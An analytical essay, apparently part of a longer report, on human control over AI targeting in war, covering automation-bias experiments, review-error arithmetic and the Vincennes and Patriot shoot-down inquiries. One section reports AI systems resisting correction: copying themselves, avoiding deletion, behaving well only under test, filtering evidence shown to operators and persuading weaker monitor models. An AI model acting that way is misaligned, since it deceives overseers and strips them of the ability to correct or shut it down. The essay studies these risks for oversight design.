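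| | Enemy reviews | Enemy skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Army reviews | 3 | 1 |
| Army skips review | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the enemy does, the army does better by skipping the review. The enemy reasons the same way, so both skip it and get a payoff of 2, although both would get 3 if they kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. No machine sought power, and replacing the generals would not restore the reviews, because their successors would face the same choice.

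The critics can answer that people influence these rankings too. If a review adds only two minutes to a 25-minute attack, skipping it may not be worth the extra mistakes. An agreement both sides could verify would also make cheating less attractive. However, this answer requires states to change the incentives together, which is much harder than holding one commander responsible.

People can also keep their formal authority but lose the understanding they need to use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, is less afraid of killer robots than of a world in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any more. Something similar could happen at a headquarters if its officers had relied on targeting software for so long that none could assess a target without it. Sparrow and Henschke's minotaurs, teams in which the machine does the thinking, could arise this way without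 anyone ordering the change.

Citizens could lose influence as well. Governments listen to their people partly because they need taxes and soldiers. Conscripts may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler with a fleet of drones has to persuade far fewer people.

One objection is that a group can lose relative power without becoming worse off. European aristocrats lost much of their influence during industrialisation, yet many still lived comfortably. But an officer's authority over a strike exists largely to protect other people, and the officer's comfort after losing that authority would not protect them.

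All this supports Bode and Huelss's account of gradual loss more than Zweibelson's account of a sudden takeover.

### Systems that resist correction

Critics have a harder time answering the concern that very capable systems may resist correction. Even without hatred or a wish to rule, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off or altered, because it could then no longer achieve that goal.

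There is already some evidence of such behaviour. Zweibelson mentions AI systems that tried to copy parts of themselves online, leave messages for later versions or avoid deletion. The Harvard Crimson refers to hacking by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents in July 2026, though hacking is not the same as resisting correction. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, which suggests that developers can't take obedience for granted. None of these reports describes an AI system taking over a weapon.

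This possibility matters for targeting because most accounts of meaningful control assume that the machine presents its evidence honestly. An operator with ten minutes to watch the drone video would normally notice a family climbing into the van. If the software selects the footage and leaves the family out, more time will not help. Testing is also less useful if a system behaves well only when it detects a test. Zweibelson discusses using weaker but trusted models to watch stronger ones, but warns that a stronger model may persuade the weaker ones to help it.

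The critics' focus on existing weapons is therefore not enough for much more capable systems. But institutions still matter, because people decide whether to connect such a system to weapons. They can also keep a separate video feed and a power cutoff that the software cannot reach. They have to install these safeguards before they need them, since a system that resists correction may also resist the installation.

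### What policymakers look for and overlook

A policymaker's view of who is taking control from whom affects which evidence the policymaker asks for.

| Framing | What a policymaker looks for | What a policymaker may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take decisions | Deception, resistance to shutdown, operators locked out | Officers who approve the output of a simple program without checking it |
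| People hand decisions over | Laws, orders and treaties that delegate authority or forbid it | Control that erodes without any formal decision |
| Companies take decisions from states | Contracts, software updates, the supplier's power to withdraw service | An army's own choice to strike faster |
| Control erodes in existing weapons (Bode and Huelss) | Crews' routines, the time they have and how often they refuse | A sudden jump in what machines can do |
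| AI depends on institutions (Lindsay) | Data, testing, maintenance and staff | Systems that soon need less human support |
| People use machines as an alibi | Who chose the targets and set the pace | Competition that leaves each side little choice |

Suppose a defence minister is about to buy a program that recommends targets. If she fears a machine takeover, she may spend the whole budget on securing the software and never ask how long officers spend reviewing each recommendation. If she considers a takeover science fiction, she may measure that time carefully but let the same software control the video, the log and the abort button. She can ask for review times whatever she thinks about superintelligence. A separate video feed and abort channel cost more, but they are justified even if she does not expect a takeover, because they also protect against ordinary software faults.

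## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

Experiments can test whether officers would notice a bad recommendation, because the experimenters plant the errors and so know which recommendations are bad. Commanders rarely know this during a war. The time officers spend on each recommendation indicates their workload, but not whether they would notice a bad one.

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who approves a strike on a baker's van because the software labels it a command vehicle makes an error of commission. If the label is right, but the officer overlooks a family beside the vehicle because the software did not flag them, that is an error of omission. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good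 advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

### Soldiers, cadets and trainee officers

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a real targeting program. The two experiments had 2,015 participants in total, according to the abstract reproduced by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information, and they found no evidence of automation bias.

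This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, although Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. But comparing approval rates only shows whether soldiers trust a program more or less than a human analyst. If they approved 90 percent of the analysts' proposals and 80 percent of the program's, they would trust the program less but might still approve most of its mistakes. A commenter on Schneier's blog also wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they were being watched.

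Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether people recognise bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their mind. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

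Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Using a statistical model, they estimated that cadets would switch to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, and civilians 18.2 percent. The cadets changed their answers more often with a tested adviser (8.5 percent of rounds) than with one still in testing (4.6 percent), while the civilians made hardly any distinction.

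The researchers think West Point's training may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random and AI had become much more familiar between 2022 and 2025. The civilians also did much worse in the practice rounds. They got 52 percent right, about what guessing would achieve, while the cadets got 77 percent. The difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the model cannot adjust for everything that distinguishes a cadet from a civilian student.

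The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to the AI. It appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. Taken literally, it would mean that participants rejected nearly all the correct advice. More likely, the count includes rounds in which they already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

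The civilians came from a larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the aircraft task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them more likely to over-rely on it than no introduction at all. But the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the quiz questions about AI correctly, so the group who knew most probably included few real experts.

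*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, from a smaller Australian project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports almost no influence in either direction. In 2024, trainee officers watched filmed scenes and used a mouse to aim at a person who appeared with a rifle, a gun, a phone or a camera. They had to shoot if the person showed hostile intent and otherwise hold their fire. Some clips carried text labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear, so they blurred it and tested another 27, with the same result.

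The object in the person's hand mattered far more. In one set of clear clips, replacing the rifle with an oddly shaped camera reduced the estimated probability of a correct decision from 94 to 32 percent. The trainees were mostly confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones. With so few participants, the project could easily have missed a moderate effect of the labels. But the results suggest that people who trust what they see may ignore a machine's advice even when it could correct their mistakes.

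### Advice that people cannot check

People deferred to a machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They took part in a simulated drone mission, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but its advice was random.

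When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 percent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent before they heard the robot to 53.8 percent after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. They were less likely to reverse an identification of civilians than of enemies, which suggests that they took the task seriously. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect.

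Whether the participants trusted the robot too much is debatable. They were only about 55 percent confident in their own first answers, and nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Someone who remembers poorly may reasonably defer to a machine designed for the job. Even so, the robot's useless advice continued to influence them when they didn't learn the outcomes. That is also a danger in targeting, where an army may never establish who was in a vehicle. An operator who sees a label and a confidence score, but not the drone video, is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants, whereas the West Point cadets could compare the advice with the aircraft.

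Even experts who can see the evidence sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

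Language models may have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used an advanced language model for diagnosis. Fluent, confident prose might make bad advice more persuasive than a coloured box does, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

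In targeting, the person may also know something the machine does not. Mary Cummings, whose work on Tomahawk missiles Sharkey cites in arguing against human approval of a machine's choice, studied this problem with Stephanie Guerlain. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes their experiment, in which 64 engineering students had to redirect a missile already in flight to a target that had just appeared. The students used a paper chart listing the missiles, their current targets and the time left to redirect each one. In one of two trials, the chart also had circles showing how highly a computer rated each option. For half of the students, this rating was wrong because it did not account for a piece of intelligence they had received.

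The ratings made the students significantly faster but did not significantly change their overall accuracy. Students with a wrong rating chose the right missile less often than those with a correct one. This fits automation bias, although the wrong ratings came with extra intelligence that may have made the task harder by itself. The students were also choosing a missile, not deciding whether the target was lawful.

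Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, expected strike planners to rely more on automation as their deadlines tightened. The planners did use the automation significantly more often, but their strategies for solving the problem did not change significantly.

### Omissions and cognitive offloading

These experiments mostly concern errors of commission, because each trial presents a recommendation that the participant can accept or reject. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their aircraft task could not measure omissions. In targeting, omissions may be the harder problem. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes a commander who sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends from a commander who never sees the alternatives because the system has filtered them out. The second commander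 could judge every proposal correctly and still miss a better option.

Omissions are a risk of cognitive offloading, or handing part of one's mental work to a machine, but the practice is often sensible. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who tried to help would make a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that requiring a human in the loop can create a false sense of security and may increase the risk of accidents. But catapult launches are very similar to each other, so engineers can test the computer thoroughly before they tell pilots to keep their hands off the stick, whereas a program that searches a town for command vehicles will encounter situations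 that nobody has tested.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it was taken away, even in ambiguous cases that the AI had not shown them how to classify. The errors did not decline over successive trials, which suggests that the participants had learned a faulty rule and were not merely out of practice. An army that switches off a faulty targeting program might therefore also have to retrain its analysts.

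### Do people and AI do better together?

Experiments differ so much in task and design that researchers also pool their results. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the machine worked, but that people with more automation coped worse when it failed. This drawback was most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action, the second and third of the four stages that Parasuraman and his co-authors had proposed.

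Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23). Combining them helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better.

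*AutoAnalysis* (2026) continually repeats the exercise, using AI agents to find new papers and extract their results. In October 2026 the difference was −0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The gap remains after two more years of research, although the two estimates cover different sets of experiments and their confidence intervals overlap.

These averages do not show that armies should remove the reviewer. The benchmark is demanding because a team can do better than a person alone and still fail it by doing worse than the AI alone. An army also needs to know whether the person or the AI is better at the particular judgment. A program that recognises vehicles better than any analyst may be worse at deciding whether the people beside them are civilians. Finally, a single accuracy score often counts all mistakes equally. In targeting, wrongly approving a strike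 can kill civilians, while wrongly rejecting one leaves a lawful target in place, though someone may propose it again.

### The arithmetic of review

The difference between the two mistakes is easiest to see with numbers. In this invented example, 10 percent of a program's proposals are wrong. Reviewers catch 30 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 5 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would decide as follows:

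| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong proposals | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The reviewers wrongly approve 7 percent of all proposals and wrongly reject 4.5 percent. In general, if a share *e* of proposals is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones and reject a share *f* of the sound ones, they wrongly approve *e*(1 − *c*) of all proposals and wrongly reject *f*(1 − *e*).

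The review produces 115 mistakes, whereas approving everything would have produced 100. By accuracy alone, the program does better without its reviewers, as Vaccaro and colleagues found where AI outperforms people. But the reviewers prevented 30 wrongful strikes, though they also blocked 45 lawful ones. The review is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a blocked lawful one, and most people would surely say it is far worse than that.

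Review still gives weak protection, reducing the share of wrong targets among approved strikes from 10 percent to about 7.6 percent. An inspector could not detect this weakness from the rejection rate, because reviewers who rejected 75 proposals at random would have the same rate but catch only seven or eight of the wrong ones. To tell the two groups apart, the inspector would have to know which proposals were wrong.

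Reviewers also cannot detect some errors from the file alone. If only 60 of the 100 wrong proposals contain a clue that a reviewer could find, even perfect reviewers would approve the other 40. More time or better training could raise the number reviewers catch from 30 to at most 60. To catch more, they would need other sources, such as a second video feed or an analyst who starts without the program's proposal.

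A more accurate program helps, but people may then check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 2 percent of proposals were wrong and reviewers caught 10 percent of those, they would wrongly approve 18 in 1,000 instead of 70. But even at this much lower rate, a faster program can lead to more wrongful approvals in total because it makes more proposals. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the rate of wrongful approvals were 7 percent for the human-led process and 1.8 percent for the AI system, the yearly totals would be 7 and about 330.

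### Training, explanations and other remedies

Training and experience seem to help, although researchers have mostly compared people who already differed in them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers. Wrong suggestions misled Dratsch's very experienced radiologists less than the novices, but still often. Training cannot make up for a poor display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, draws on the design of Airbus and Boeing aircraft to argue that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots.

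There is some evidence that practising with a faulty aid changes people's behaviour more than practising with one that always works. A course that only shows a targeting program working correctly may therefore prepare people poorly for when it fails.

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made people more willing to accept a machine's advice and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But closing the gap between approvals of human and machine proposals is an improvement only if the additional strikes are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite research that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The more effective designs make users engage with the advice and verify it independently. Users could check the advice if an explanation gave the coordinates and time of a video clip, but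 not if it only asserted that the vehicle "matches known patterns".

Another approach is to slow people down. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making users deliberate before they receive the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants already had to commit to an answer before they heard the robot's, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A delay is unlikely to help people who have no evidence for their first answer.

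People may also check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. An army might achieve something similar by requiring a written reason for each approval. Requiring one only for refusals would make approval easier than refusal.

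Software can also check for misplaced trust. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) asked 116 people to look for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could become less reliable in bad weather. When a participant's behaviour suggested too much trust, the system displayed a cue to reconsider. Simple cues significantly improved people's decisions about when to rely on the drone. However, the system has to detect when the automation is unreliable, which is harder when an enemy is using decoys than when it is raining.

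After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain planned a more cautious remedy, in which the Tomahawk interface would list every missile that could reach a new target but not recommend one. The computer would still help with the tedious search, but the operator would choose the missile. An army that took the same approach to targeting would keep software that retrieves evidence, as in the example of the six analysts, but give up the program that proposes targets. Its targeting would be somewhat slower as a result.

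### What laboratory tasks miss about trained crews

The error rates from experiments with civilians could be too high or too low for a real headquarters, because none of the experiments reproduced its conditions. The volunteers had no one to ask and nothing at stake if they misidentified an aircraft on a screen. A trained crew knows its equipment and the rules of engagement and can call another unit to check a doubtful identification, so it may catch errors that a volunteer would miss. But a crew may also make more errors if it has worked for 14 hours, fears an incoming attack or has a commander who dislikes delays.

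Fatigue, for instance, affects some parts of a decision more than others. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants looked for undersea threats, sometimes with a system that pointed out possible targets. As they tired, their detection with the system did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired officer might therefore score as well as usual on a test of accuracy but be less willing to listen to a colleague's doubts.

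The experiments are also short, and the machine's advice in them is often wrong. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and about half of its recommendations were wrong. Officers who review sound proposals for weeks have much less reason to expect a mistake, and may miss one that a volunteer on the lookout for tricks would notice. Experiments on volunteers working alone also cannot reveal problems caused by official procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if those procedures call for more trust in a program than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers and not with an individual's bias.

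An army could answer some of these questions itself. During an exercise that lasts whole shifts, it could mix wrong proposals with sound ones, at a realistically low rate, and count how many of the wrong ones its crews reject. It would also have to include cases in which the program fails to report a danger visible in the video, or it would again measure only errors of commission.

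## Inquiries into air-defence accidents

For decades, air-defence crews have supervised weapons that can select targets. Unlike volunteers in experiments, they work under real threat. When they shoot down the wrong aircraft, official investigators reconstruct what the machine displayed and what the crew did. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread largely correct data and destroyed an airliner. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American missile crews fired on two friendly aircraft that their system had classified as missiles.

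### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The ship shot it down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

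| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What people did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | An operator marks it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a code that Iranian F-14 fighters use, and another labels the aircraft "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. One officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge this |
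| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Another ship, the USS Sides, gives the last warning. Late in this minute, an operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The airliner was labelled an F-14 because of a signal wrongly attributed to it. Aircraft answer "identification friend or foe" (IFF) queries with coded replies, and the airliner sent only a code that any aircraft may use. Fogarty concluded that an operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but that his IFF device stayed set to the airfield's range for almost 90 seconds because operators had to change the range by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code he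 saw.

Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The big screens in front of the captain showed position, course, speed and the label "F-14", but not altitude, which appeared only as a number on small readouts at the consoles. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had such a readout directly in front of him, and would have seen that the aircraft was climbing if he had glanced at it. He relied on the operators instead, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". Other checks were misleading or uninformative. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and it had taken off 27 minutes later than any scheduled flight.

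The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun, while the ship turned so sharply that books and equipment fell off the consoles. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, judged that the captain effectively had less than a minute to decide.

Fogarty found no negligence. Drawing on advice from navy medical specialists, he suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which operators who already believed they were tracking an F-14 unconsciously made the data fit. The captain, he added, might not have fired if relying on Aegis alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because the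 aircraft was still flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle, although the inquiry recorded that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the fight. Crist had reported an administrative censure of one person, but the defence secretary wanted it withdrawn, according to a memorandum in another release of the file, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

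Before the report came out, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported the view of Pentagon sources that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data. The sailors had made mistakes, but blaming them also shielded the machine from blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. The machine's designers had left altitude off the main screens and built an IFF device that could pick up signals from somewhere other than the tracked aircraft.

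### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army used in Iraq against ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. Patriot's computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew of one battery saw an icon indicating that such a missile was coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

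The crew could check very little. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They could send encrypted IFF queries, but their equipment did not hold the codes for the simpler queries that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.

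The Patriot crew could also have waited. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The board also blamed Patriot's classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. Other contributory factors it identified included the rules of engagement, the missing codes and links, the Tornado's IFF and the planning of air routes. US Central Command placed more emphasis on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and said the crew followed existing procedures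 and rules.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) examined both cases, but its full report is classified, and the public summary omits how long the second crew had and what it could check.

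The board had three main criticisms. First, the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, air-defence units did not share enough information. Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

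Whether the software deserves a crew's trust can depend on the ratio of friendly flights to real missiles, which differs between wars. If, hypothetically, the software mistook one in 5,000 friendly flights for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about eight false alarms. With nine real missiles, nearly half of all alarms would be false, but with 900, fewer than 1 percent would be.

Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, written for the Army Research Laboratory, that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not reflect this. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking soldiers into account when developing equipment.) The Army's own board of inquiry criticised that training as "rote drills" and thought the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According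 to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

The Patriot crew in Kuwait who fired on the Tornado followed a machine's wrong advice, as many people did in the laboratory experiments. The Vincennes crew made nearly the opposite mistake when they trusted one another over a machine that showed the correct altitude. Telling crews to be more sceptical of automation might have helped the Patriot crew, but not the Vincennes crew.

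### What changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, find a way to make the IFF device follow the selected aircraft, and train crews in exercises that include simulated airliners. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These were sensible remedies for the faults on the Vincennes, but Patriot's developers seem to have learned little from the case. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in the Army's MANPRINT documents on Patriot, even though Patriot had much in common with the ship's Aegis system.

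After the Tornado accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that a cockpit warning cover every way the equipment could fail. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. The IFF check and the cockpit warning dealt with a specific fault and did not depend on anyone's judgment under pressure.

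The Army's changes to Patriot were more ambitious. It rewrote much of the software and tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion level, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. Crews trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 for an operational test of the new arrangement. Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test.

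The new design may not have been at fault, because the crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. This made the test a poor measure of the software and the coordination centre. It was better evidence about the Army, which had known about the training problem since 2003 and still sent poorly prepared crews. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new version than the existing standard provided. Hawley saw progress, including revised training that emphasised active thinking over drills, but called it a tentative first step.

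### Has practice lowered the standard?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that such accidents are part of a longer decline in human control. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems and studied human-machine interaction in four, including Aegis and Patriot, that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that as designers handed more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

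Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators may be unable to deliberate before firing, because the system is too fast and complex and the demands on them are too great. Control has also come to mean less over time, as each new automated function has reduced what operators do. Bode and Watts believe that decades of such changes have created a norm, an unspoken understanding that a reduced human role is appropriate. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, and diplomats who see no problem with these systems may accept the weak supervision that comes with them. The argument builds on one Bode made with Huelss.

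Bode and Watts want a treaty to require three conditions besides the ability to abort an attack. Operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. They must understand the situation around them. They must also be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. Their training had not prepared them for Patriot's classification errors, they lacked the wider air picture, and the Army had taught them to trust the system.

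The usual argument for automation is that people cannot stop fast missiles unaided. War on the Rocks gives ship self-defence as a case in which having a human in the loop may work less well. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary committee, describes one such weapon, the Phalanx gun. It protects ships at short range, can reportedly track six targets at once and, in automatic mode, fires on incoming missiles without immediate supervision. Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 also supports the argument. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

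All three targets in these accidents were aircraft, not missiles. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, and the captain of the Vincennes had minutes, enough time for someone to read an altitude aloud. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had less time. Hawley gives under 10 seconds and the British inquiry gives a minute, perhaps because they counted from different moments. Speed justifies automatic fire against real missiles, but it does not justify broad criteria, missing codes or a habit of never doubting the screen.

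The crews could not have known this. If a real anti-radiation missile had been approaching, waiting could have killed them. The captain of the Vincennes also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Much of what would have prevented these accidents had to be done before the crews faced a deadline. This favours Cummings's emphasis on testing and preparation over Bode and Watts's emphasis on the moment of use.

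Bode and Watts make a stronger case about practice than about the norm. Their catalogue and case studies support the claim that operators now supervise more and do less. To show that the *accepted* standard has fallen, they would also need a baseline for what armed forces used to consider adequate. The Army's board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board did not accept the practice they found in 2003, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control. Yet the 2006 test suggests that much of a practice can continue after official criticism, and Bode and Watts argue that such criticism has never led to a fundamental reassessment of automation in air defence. The Vincennes case fits their account less well, because the crew would have done better to pay more attention to the machine.

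### Gaps in the accident record

Investigators rarely examine engagements that go well, so accident files cannot show how often human supervision works. The day before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, another American ship, the USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14. Nobody died, and the Vincennes file covers the incident in one sentence. A crew that correctly overrules a false alarm may leave even less of a record.

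The same accidents can look common or rare, depending on what they are compared with. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq hit friendly aircraft, or 18 percent, which indicates how far to trust a decision to fire. Those two losses came in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which indicates how much danger a pilot was in. Neither rate measures how well the crews supervised the system, because that depends on how many false alarms they caught.

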